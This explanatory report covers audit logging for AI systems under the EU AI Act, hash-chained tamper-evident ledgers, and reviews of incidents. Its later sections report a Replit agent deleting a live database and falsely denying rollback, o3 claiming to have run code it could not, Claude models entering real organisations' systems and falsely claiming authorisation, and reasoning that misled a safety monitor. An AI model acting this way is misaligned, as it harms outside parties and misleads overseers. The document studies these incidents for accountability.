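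A language model first reads the legislation and writes each requirement as a formal rule, citing the clause it came from. Software then converts the rules into logic and applies them to structured facts about an applicant, without using the language model. The result shows which rules the software ran, whether the applicant met or failed each one, and the clause each one came from.

One of the company's tests uses an invented law on spacecraft crews. Pilots need 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt whatever their age. In logical form:

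eligible = (hours and licence) or (aged 60 and not orbital) or (1,000 hours)

A 25-year-old with 1,500 hours and no licence fails the first two parts but passes the third, the 1,000-hour rule, so the software returns "eligible". Claude Opus 4.6 got this case right in only one of three runs. A reviewer can confirm the cause by lowering the hours to 900, which changes the result to "not eligible". This test takes almost no effort and gives the same result every time.

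The design also helps reviewers answer the fifth question, which system produced the answer. Simpson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's score on a set of insurance cases rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, although its name and version hadn't changed. A customer who recorded only the name couldn't know which behaviour applied on a given day. A stored set of rules doesn't change until someone replaces it, and the system keeps the earlier versions.

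The software matched the expected answers in all 225 of the company's main test cases. This shows that it ran its rules correctly, but not that the rules capture the law. A model that misread the legislation could write a wrong rule, which the software would apply as written. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge this limit and rely on test cases written by experts to catch such mistakes.

The citations linking each rule to the law are a weaker part of the design. The language model writes them, and when one is missing or invalid, the software looks for the clause closest in meaning to the rule. According to the paper, this fallback may sometimes choose a closely related but wrong clause. The fallback uses the same kind of search that attaches sources to a finished answer, so it can't show where the rule came from.

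The paper describes the model's own citations as more reliable because the model "knows which source material it used". The planted-text experiments give good reason to doubt that. The expert test cases may also miss wrong citations because they compare outcomes, and a rule can give the right outcome while citing the wrong clause. The company could reduce the risk by marking every citation that came from the fallback and having a lawyer check it before the rule is used. There are far fewer rules than decisions, so this is much less work than checking a citation for each applicant.

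A system like this suits decisions that follow written rules and rest on facts someone can enter in a form. It couldn't write a report to Congress. The roads department could use one to compare a lorry's weight with a bridge's limit, and the record would show which rule the approval was based on. But if somebody had entered the bridge's limit as 60 tonnes, from the old survey, the software would still approve the 55-tonne lorry, and the reviewer would have to find out where the 60-tonne figure came from.

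## Event logs under the EU AI Act and tamper-evident ledgers

A reviewer can test a document's influence on an answer only if software saved the model's original input. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, will require many systems to be able to log events automatically, but it does not specify most of what the logs must contain. Researchers have proposed more detailed records that also reveal later tampering.

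### What the Act requires a system to log

The logging duty covers high-risk systems. These include AI for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its life. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

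- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have changed substantially
- helping the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to monitor it after sale
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation

The purposes listed in Article 12 don't include reconstructing a single answer. The article requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and for most systems it doesn't mention retrieved passages, outputs or model versions. AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each use of the model and giving every dataset and training run a unique identifier. This reading is sensible because a provider could hardly explain unwanted behaviour without the input that caused it. But a provider might argue that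 a log of little more than times and error messages was appropriate for its system.

Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 14 requires two qualified people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum work.

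If such a system mistook a passer-by for a wanted man, a reviewer could retrieve the image and find out who had confirmed the match. The minimum log would contain no image of a wanted man the system failed to recognise, because it covers only inputs that produced a match. It also leaves out the software version.

### Keeping logs and documents

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, set a different period. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Someone reviewing a decision two years later may therefore find the technical documentation but no logs. If the roads department in the bridge case had used the 60-tonne answer to plan a permanent route for heavy lorries, the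 deck might have failed long after the six-month minimum had passed.

Article 12 doesn't require logs to be protected against alteration. Article 15 requires systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance, but that doesn't clearly cover an authorised administrator who edits a log.

Article 11 requires the provider to write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include:

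- the system's purpose, version and architecture
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- datasheets on the training data, covering where it came from and how people selected, labelled and cleaned it
- test procedures, metrics and reports, which the people responsible must date and sign
- changes the provider makes during the system's life

This closely resembles what the Pentagon means by traceability, including the datasheets that the Defense Innovation Board recommended in 2019. Smaller companies may provide the same elements in simplified form.

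### Who has to comply, and when

The Act doesn't apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor operates them. A European army could therefore use a system like GenAI.mil without any duty to log under the Act. If border police used the same software, the Act could still cover their use.

Even in an EU country, the bridge system might not count as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists safety components for managing road traffic as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, limits safety functions to those intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Its explanatory text excludes tools meant solely for user assistance or efficiency. A general assistant for searching council files would probably fall outside the category, although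 the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people. The Act might therefore not require the department to log the assistant's answers, though the department might have good reasons to do so.

The duties for high-risk systems haven't started yet. They would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The regulation cites delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. Some accounts still give the old date, including *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models.

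Many products will have longer to comply. A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until the design changes significantly. That rule is easy to apply to a lift, but a company that sells a language-model product may change the model or its instructions every few weeks. The explanatory text doesn't make clear which of those updates would count as a significant change.

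Standards should eventually supply much of the detail that Article 12 leaves out. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and that a European one was out for comment. The European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), has sections on levels of traceability, choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice over time, and protecting logs. The section on protecting logs could fill Article 12's gap on alteration.

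The standards bodies agreed in October 2025 on exceptional measures to speed up their AI work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They adopted a related standard on quality management in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). But following a standard gives a company a legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and had its reference published in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

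### An audit ledger for the whole life of a system

The ledger that Ojewale and colleagues propose is more specific than Article 12. It records how people built and changed a system as well as how they used it, and it logs human decisions as separate events.

| Stage | Examples of events | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Dataset registered, fine-tuning started, evaluation finished | Which data, code and test results lie behind a version |
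| Deployment | Deployment completed, serving settings changed | Which version was running, with which instructions |
| Operation | Request and response, safety filter triggered, incident opened | When people used the system and what problems they noticed |
| Human decisions | Approval, risk waiver, statement about licensing or testing | Who authorised a step, why and under what conditions |

Small programs called emitters write the ledger entries. They run inside tools the team already uses, so the team doesn't have to rebuild its system around the ledger. In the prototype, one emitter plugs into a training script and another into the web server that passes requests to the model. The person approving a release uses a third program to enter their name, their reasons and the scope of the approval.

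The entries go into an append-only store, where software can add entries but shouldn't change or remove them. Every entry has a time, an event type, an actor, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Auditors can use these identifiers to list one deployment's events in order and to compare two versions. They can also check the store for alterations and export part of it for an investigation. An organisation can require an approval entry before every deployment entry, so that an unapproved release is easy to spot.

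In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft notes after patients' visits. The patient safety office notices that follow-up of abnormal test results has often been late, and that many of the doctors involved had used the assistant. The ledger could show when somebody changed the template for follow-up plans and whether doctors had to edit the drafts. If the delays began the week after a change, the hospital would know where to look first, but it would still have to review the patients' charts.

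The design is plausible, and adding an emitter to a training script takes a few lines of code. However, Ojewale and colleagues built only a small demonstration and didn't test whether it helps auditors find faults faster or more accurately.

### A hash chain with three entries

The store relies on hashes to reveal alterations. A hash is a short code of fixed length that software calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second text that gives the same hash. The prototype uses a standard function called SHA-256 and includes the previous entry's hash in each calculation:

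hash of an entry = SHA-256(contents of the entry + hash of the previous entry)

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the word "GENESIS" instead. Here are three entries from the bridge case, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, search returns both surveys | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:14, model answers "60 tonnes" | 7c1e | b402 |
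| 3 | 09:31, planner approves the 55-tonne lorry | b402 | e95a |

After the accident, someone changes "60" to "40" in the second entry, so that the planner appears to have ignored a correct answer. An auditor's software recalculates the hashes. The first is still 7c1e, but the second is now 3d8f instead of the stored b402, so the software reports a mismatch at entry 2.

A more careful forger would also replace the second entry's own hash, b402, with 3d8f. The check would then fail at entry 3, which still contains b402 as its previous hash. The forger would have to put 3d8f into entry 3 and recalculate that entry's hash, which might come out as 51c7. All three entries would then be consistent, and the altered log would pass the check.

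A hash chain therefore can't protect a log from someone who can rewrite everything after the altered entry, unless a copy of a later hash is kept where the forger can't reach it. If the department had sent e95a to an outside auditor on the evening of the approval, the auditor would see that the chain now ended in 51c7 instead. Deleting the last entry leaves a shorter but valid chain, and the auditor's copy would expose that too.

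Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log. This claim is too strong for their prototype, which has only the chain. For more demanding uses, they suggest adding digital signatures or sending hashes to an outside timestamping service. Signatures stop a forger who lacks the secret key, but an organisation that signs its own log could sign a false version. Hashes held outside are better protection against the organisation itself, provided it sends them often. If it sends one only at midnight, someone can still rewrite that day's entries before then.

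A tamper-evident ledger doesn't ensure that the original entries are true. If the software records the wrong model version, the ledger will preserve the mistake. It also can't reveal an event that nobody logged, such as a planner getting a second answer from a chatbot on a private phone. An organisation can look for some omissions by comparing the log with records that others keep. If the model's supplier billed for 1,000 requests and the log contains 960, the organisation should investigate the difference.

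### What to log for one answer

A useful log for a system that retrieves documents has to preserve the model's full input, its output and what people did next. The table applies this to the bridge case.

| What to save | In the bridge case | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier's exact version identifier | Which system produced the answer? |
| Instructions | The full text telling the model how to use the passages | Which system produced the answer? |
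| Settings | Search settings, randomness, limit on answer length | Which system produced the answer? |
| Retrieved passages | Their full text and order, with each file's name, version and marking | Does the source exist, and was it before the model? |
| Output | "60 tonnes", the citation and any reasoning the supplier provides | Does the source support the statement? |
| Reviewer | The planner's name, the files they opened and the approval | Who acted on the answer? |

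Every entry should record the time and a request number shared by all entries for that request, so that a reviewer can connect the planner's approval with the answer that led to it. The log should also store the passages exactly as the model received them, because a link to the complete file would not show which parts the model was given. Retrieval software often splits long files into pieces, so the model might have received the page with the 60-tonne limit but not the cover page marking the survey as superseded.

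With this log, the department could find out which surveys the software gave the model, which system answered and who approved the lorry. It could also read the cited passage to confirm that it contained the figure. But a saved passage can be false, as the invented opinions in *Mata* were, so the department would have to check the survey against the engineers' records.

The log proves only what the software gave the model, so it wouldn't show whether the 2019 survey affected the answer. But it does supply the input for an experiment that could show this.

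*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions is not enough to comply with Article 12, because many serious failures come from poor oversight or confusion about who was responsible for a task. This seems too demanding as a reading of the law, since Article 12 requires the names of reviewers only for biometric systems, but it is sound advice. If a log shows that the planner approved the lorry 17 minutes after the answer, a reader still can't tell whether the planner thought they were making the final decision or expected an engineer to check it.

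### Privacy, secrecy and volume

A complete log can itself be a risk. People type medical details, legal problems and trade secrets into AI systems, and the retrieved passages may be just as sensitive. Ojewale and colleagues also warn that employers could use logs to monitor their staff. They recommend storing as little personal content as possible and recording who reads the log.

Their prototype saves a hash of each request and response, with at most a short preview. This protects privacy, but a hash can't be turned back into text, so it is of little use by itself to someone investigating an answer. The hash can only confirm that a copy from elsewhere is unchanged. They suggest keeping fuller logs separately, with tighter access, and pointing to them from the ledger.

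This separation also helps with erasure. European data protection law sometimes gives people the right to have their data deleted, which conflicts with a store that nobody may change. If the chain contains only a hash of the text, the organisation can delete the text without making the chain fail its check. For short texts, the software should add a random value before calculating the hash and store that value with the text. Otherwise somebody could hash every plausible load limit and see which one matched. After deletion, a reviewer can still prove that an exchange took place, but not what it contained.

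Organisations that share responsibility for a system may not want to share their logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each organisation publish signed references to its log entries, along with a few non-sensitive details such as version numbers. An auditor could then check, for example, that a bank's records match its supplier's without seeing the training data, but would have to trust the supplier's summary of anything it kept secret.

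Text logs need relatively little storage. Suppose each answer involves 4,000 words of instructions, passages and output, or about 24 kilobytes. A system that gives 10,000 answers a day would produce roughly 88 gigabytes a year, which would fit on an ordinary phone. Agents that work in many steps produce much more, particularly if the software saves the whole context again at every step.

Reading the log is harder. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes software that splits an AI system's output into single claims and looks for evidence for each one, including in the system's own logs. In 840 runs of an eight-agent financial adviser, the software checked 23,093 claims and classed 12.6% as unsupported, which would leave about 2,900 for people to review. A model made these judgments, and the paper reports no comparison with human reviewers. Like other tools that match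 sources to finished text, the software can't show that the AI system relied on the evidence found.

### Answers that vary and models that change

A reviewer who runs a saved input again may get a different answer, because many systems choose words partly at random. The log still records what happened, since it contains the answer the planner saw, but the reviewer has to repeat any follow-up experiment enough times to allow for the variation.

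The problem is more serious if the original model no longer exists. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers change a model's parameters, safety filters and hidden instructions after release. Customers also change the collections it searches. A customer using a closed model can log only the version name the supplier reports, and GPT-5.4's results on one set of insurance cases changed within weeks while the name stayed the same. The roads department could ask the model the same 20 questions every morning and log the answers. A sudden shift in the answers would suggest that something had changed, but it would not identify the change.

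The department's contract could go further and require the supplier to announce every change and keep old versions available for as long as the department keeps its logs. For high-risk systems, Article 25 of the Act will require providers to have written agreements with their model suppliers on the information and technical access the providers need to comply. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts.

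### Design documents and what actually happened

Detailed logs are still needed alongside good technical documentation, because design documents mostly describe how a system should work. The bridge system's documents might state that its search excludes superseded surveys, while the log for the day shows that it returned one. The reviewer would need the log to discover that this had happened and the documents to recognise it as a fault.

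Some of the documentation required by Annex IV records events. A signed test report shows that somebody ran a particular test on a given date, and a list of changes may show that the provider replaced the search software a week before an accident. These records can help explain a pattern in the logs.

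## Three reviews after something went wrong: Replit, Anthropic's test incidents and the Minab strike

Investigators have to work with whatever records somebody kept. When an AI agent deleted a company's database in July 2025, the user had to work out what had happened from little more than a chat window. Anthropic had complete transcripts when it investigated tests in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. The US military presumably has extensive records of its February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but it hasn't released them.

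### The deleted database

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted the app's live database of executive contacts during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. It then told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier state was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY reproduces the posts in which Lemkin reported this answer and then wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work".

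Lemkin found out by trying it. Fortune (2025) reports that he restored the data manually, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post quoting an exclusive with Replit's chief executive, credits the company. In both accounts the data still existed, so the agent's answer was false.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The Stack quotes him as saying that the company has backups and "a one-click restore for your entire project state", which contradicts the agent's earlier messages to Lemkin. The Stack also criticises Lemkin for relying on the model's output about rollback. That seems a little harsh, since a customer might reasonably expect a company's product to give correct information about its backups.

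The agent's account was therefore right about the deletion and wrong about the backups, and Lemkin couldn't tell from reading it which part was right. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent also explained its motive, writing that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. People who have broken something often write like this, and a model trained on their writing could produce the same sentence whatever had led to the deletion. A log of the agent's commands, with the messages it received just before each one, would be a much better place to look for the cause.

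Masad's main fix was to separate the development database from the live one. This should protect customers' data regardless of why the agent deleted data, so it made sense for Replit to start before anyone knew the cause. NDTV quotes Masad promising a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened".

Separating the databases doesn't correct the false answer about rollback, which might have led a more trusting customer to give up on data that still existed. Lemkin thought the agent had either made the answer up or lacked information about the options, but he had no evidence to show which. If the agent lacked information about the backups, Replit could supply it, but more documentation might not help if the agent had the information and wrote something else.

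### Code that o3 couldn't have run

Three months earlier, the non-profit research lab Transluce had described a similar problem in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). It tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code, but the model often wrote that it had run code, sometimes on its own laptop. In one conversation, it gave a user a number and wrote that it had tested the number and found it to be prime. When the user pointed out that it wasn't, the model blamed a copying mistake.

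The model's tool list was enough to refute these accounts, because the model had no tool for running code. A reviewer who had only the conversation would have seen a plausible description of a program, a machine and a clerical error, and might have spent days looking for the faulty copy.

Transluce suggested that the inventions may occur because systems like o3 discard the model's reasoning after each answer. When a user later asks how the model reached a result, it no longer has access to that reasoning.

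### Anthropic's test incidents

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, examines four incidents that occurred during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a hidden piece of information belonging to a fictional organisation. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

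| Model | How it described its targets in its reasoning | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Almost always as simulated | Published harmful software and entered a security company's database |
| An internal research model | As parts of a sealed copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company | Entered an outside system, then stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | As a real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded user records and deleted an account |
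| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | As part of the exercise | Entered an outside system and read personal data, but also tried repeatedly to abandon the task |

Anthropic had transcripts of each model's instructions, reasoning and actions, and of the results that came back. Without them, the incidents might have gone unnoticed. The incidents Anthropic found in July affected three organisations. It had reached two of them by the end of the month, and neither had detected anything.

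Even with the transcripts, Anthropic missed one incident at first. Its July search covered about 141,000 test runs but left out a set that also had internet access. Staff found the omitted runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent review. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. It used software to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access and Claude to review them. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

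Anthropic's first interpretation didn't last either. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which the company published on 30 July, largely took the models' reasoning at face value. It said that Mythos 5 believed the systems it had reached were simulated, and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By that account, the main fix was to close the connection and write clearer instructions.

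In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only basis was what Claude had said. It now attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness, which it described as a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Those findings imply that the models' training also needs fixing.

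### The evidence for recklessness

The actions alone don't establish recklessness, because a model with good reason to think everything around it was fake could have taken the same steps without being careless about anyone's safety. The reasoning is ambiguous too. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", so it had evidently recognised what was at stake. But it then concluded that the internet was simulated, and for most of the session it wrote as if that were settled.

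Anthropic tested the explanation by showing the results Mythos 5 had received, one at a time, to copies of the model that hadn't seen the rest of the session. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise signs of a real system when it wasn't in the middle of the task.

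Researchers also edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, then let the model continue. When they added evidence that the systems were real, the share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went beyond the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had taken the harmful actions only because it believed the systems were simulated, weakening that belief should have made those actions rarer.

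But the stated belief had some effect. When the researchers added a line saying that the target was a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The results fit a model that would stop if it was certain of causing real harm but carry on if it thought harm was only possible, which it seems fair to call reckless.

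The same method pointed to a different cause for Opus 4.7's actions, which evidently depended on whether the model thought it had permission. The model had written that the company was real, so the researchers expected further proof of this to make no difference. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed how often the model acted against the company, from about 69% of runs in the original version to about 67%. A notice that access wasn't permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

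When researchers asked Opus 4.7 directly whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of cases. When they then asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no authorisation. A reviewer who stopped after the first question would, in most cases, have recorded a confident but wrong answer.

Relying on a single transcript made the internal research model seem much more likely to stop than it was. In July, Anthropic had treated the fact that the model stopped as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. But when researchers replayed the session from the point where the model identified a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It might still have stopped later in the others.

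These experiments have weaknesses. Another Claude model supplied some of the simulated results, models did most of the grading, and the edited sessions began after the model had already taken many steps towards the harmful action. Anthropic writes that it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a rather weak reason here, since the company had just withdrawn a conclusion based on such reasoning. It also expresses most confidence in comparisons between edited and unedited runs where software does the grading, and these are better evidence for the finding of recklessness.

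### Whether the models concealed anything

Anthropic also states that Claude never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions. Elsewhere in the review, it says more cautiously that it found no evidence of attempts to evade oversight. It reports no experiment to test either statement, so both seem to rest on reading the transcripts.

The record of actions can support much of it. If a model erases a log, disguises a file or sends its operators a false report, that step should appear in the transcript. Reviewers who check every action and find no such step have good grounds to conclude that the model didn't hide what it did. They could strengthen that conclusion by comparing the transcript with records the model couldn't change, such as network logs.

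Written reasoning can't support a finding of no concealment nearly as well. If Mythos 5 had written that it meant to hide something, that would have been strong evidence of concealment, but the absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence against it. A model trying to mislead its overseers would have a reason to leave that sentence out, and in the hint experiments, models often omitted what had influenced them without any apparent plan to deceive.

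Anthropic's own tests add to the doubt. The company ran one of its monitors, a model that looks for dangerous behaviour, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when the reasoning was removed, but only about 1% when it was included, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The reasoning misled the monitor, whether or not Mythos 5 was trying to mislead it.

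For the internal research model, by contrast, the monitor flagged the incident when it could read the reasoning, in which the model had identified the harm, but not when it saw only the actions and results. Organisations that monitor AI agents would benefit from running their checks both with and without the reasoning, and from having a person review sessions where the results differ.

Researchers also stopped the Mythos 5 session at various points and asked whether its actions might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers when they asked normally and 27% when they described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. Anthropic considers the effect fairly small but takes it as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when talking to humans. Holding back a doubt is different from hiding an action, but someone who reads that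 the model concealed nothing may well assume it did neither.

Measurements inside the model were less conclusive. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words gave some indication that the surroundings were real. The tool's output can include made-up details, and Anthropic calls this evidence weak.

The transcripts are therefore good evidence that the models took no visible steps to hide their actions from Anthropic. They don't establish that the models' reasoning was candid. The finding also doesn't apply to the outsiders affected, since harmful software that looks like an ordinary package deceives whoever installs it.

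A direct test would give the model an easy chance to erase part of its record, and compare what it does when told in its instructions that someone will read the record with what it does when told that nobody will. The results would still be hard to interpret if the model suspected a test.

### Training records and outside reviewers

Anthropic could also consult its records of how it had built the model. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which included some early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and it became the final model. Anthropic now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, though it found no single root cause. Transcripts of the incident could not have revealed that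 choice, so reviewers needed the kind of design record that the Pentagon's traceability principle calls for.

So far this is Anthropic's account of its own products. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check some of its interpretation, but most of the other records remain private. METR's agreement gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that METR's researchers had received the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's staff.

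The findings also cover only four incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a hidden configuration error can't explain those actions.

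### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts are higher. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. With its help, the US and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

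According to Just Security, a preliminary military inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but The New York Times (2026) found that it was fenced off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on the inquiry told the newspaper that they still didn't know why the military had used old information or who had failed to verify it. The Decoder later reported that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school.

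Press accounts of AI's role in the strike have changed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. Just Security reported that the inquiry was considering human error, an AI-assisted targeting system or both, although officials thought the system was an unlikely cause.

Six months later, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly listed reliance on Palantir's system, outdated intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm as contributing factors. The headline overstates that finding. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a post in a partisan newsletter, traces the account to a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the review.

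The earlier and later accounts don't necessarily conflict, because people can rely too heavily on software that works as intended. If a system accurately displays an old entry and nobody checks it, one official might blame the people and another might blame over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has published nothing that establishes whether this happened at Minab.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That claim is hard to assess while the evidence is secret, and it may rule out only a malfunction. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If a supplier doesn't know whether its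 model was used for a particular decision, a reviewer has to get the answer from the organisation that ran it.

The Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. According to Egypt Independent, investigators had submitted their findings in April to Central Command, which runs US operations in the region. An official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN, adds that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in July that members of Congress wanted the results, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

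### Records that could separate the causes

The public record contains no output from Maven or Claude about the school, so there is no AI account to compare with the evidence. A citation to an outdated database entry might not have helped, just as the citation to the 2019 bridge survey didn't. Investigators would need records from several points in the process to distinguish between bad data, a model error and human judgment.

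| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Every version of the target's database entry, with dates and reviewers' names | Whether the entry was wrong, and whether anyone had corrected it or added a warning |
| The exact data and images that Maven received | Whether the correction or warning reached the software |
| Maven's output, any output from Claude, and the versions of both | Whether the software lost, misread or added something |
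| What each reviewer saw and opened, for how long, and what they approved | Whether a person had the information needed to stop the strike |
| Staffing records, checking rules and any complaints about them | Whether reviewers had a realistic chance of finding the error |

If the database listed the school as part of the base and contained no warning, software that passed this on unchanged would have repeated bad data, and the database would need fixing first. If the entry contained a note about a school, and Maven received it but did not show it to staff, the fault would be in the software. If the note was on the screen when somebody approved the target, investigators would have to examine that person's judgment and the conditions they were working in.

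Several of these could be true at once. An agency might fail to update an entry, a program might not display a warning prominently enough, and an officer might approve the target without checking further. The note that The Decoder mentions makes the second row of the table especially important, because a warning stored in a separate file could have been invisible to both Maven and its users.

Investigators could also replay the case, as Anthropic did with its transcripts. They could run the same version of the software on the same data, with the entry corrected, and see whether the school still appeared as a target. If a language model was involved, they would need to repeat this many times. This would show whether the correction would have reached the screen, but not whether a tired reviewer would have noticed it.

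The campaign's pace makes the reviewers' records particularly important. Defense One (2026) notes that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, but argues that the strike indicates Maven moves the process faster than people can validate each step. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long anyone had to check a target, because many people work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before. Only a log of when reviewers opened and approved each target could show the actual time.

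Semafor's military experts said that comparing old and recent satellite images could have revealed a new wall and a separate entrance, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked for one. A request and a reply in the records would show that someone had. If there was no request, investigators would want to know whether the rules required one and whether it was still anyone's job to make it.

The Pentagon may hold all or only some of these records. GAO's survey gives some reason for concern, because some defence components didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system's outputs. Interviews can fill some gaps, but a reviewer who handled many targets that day may not remember what was on the screen for one of them.
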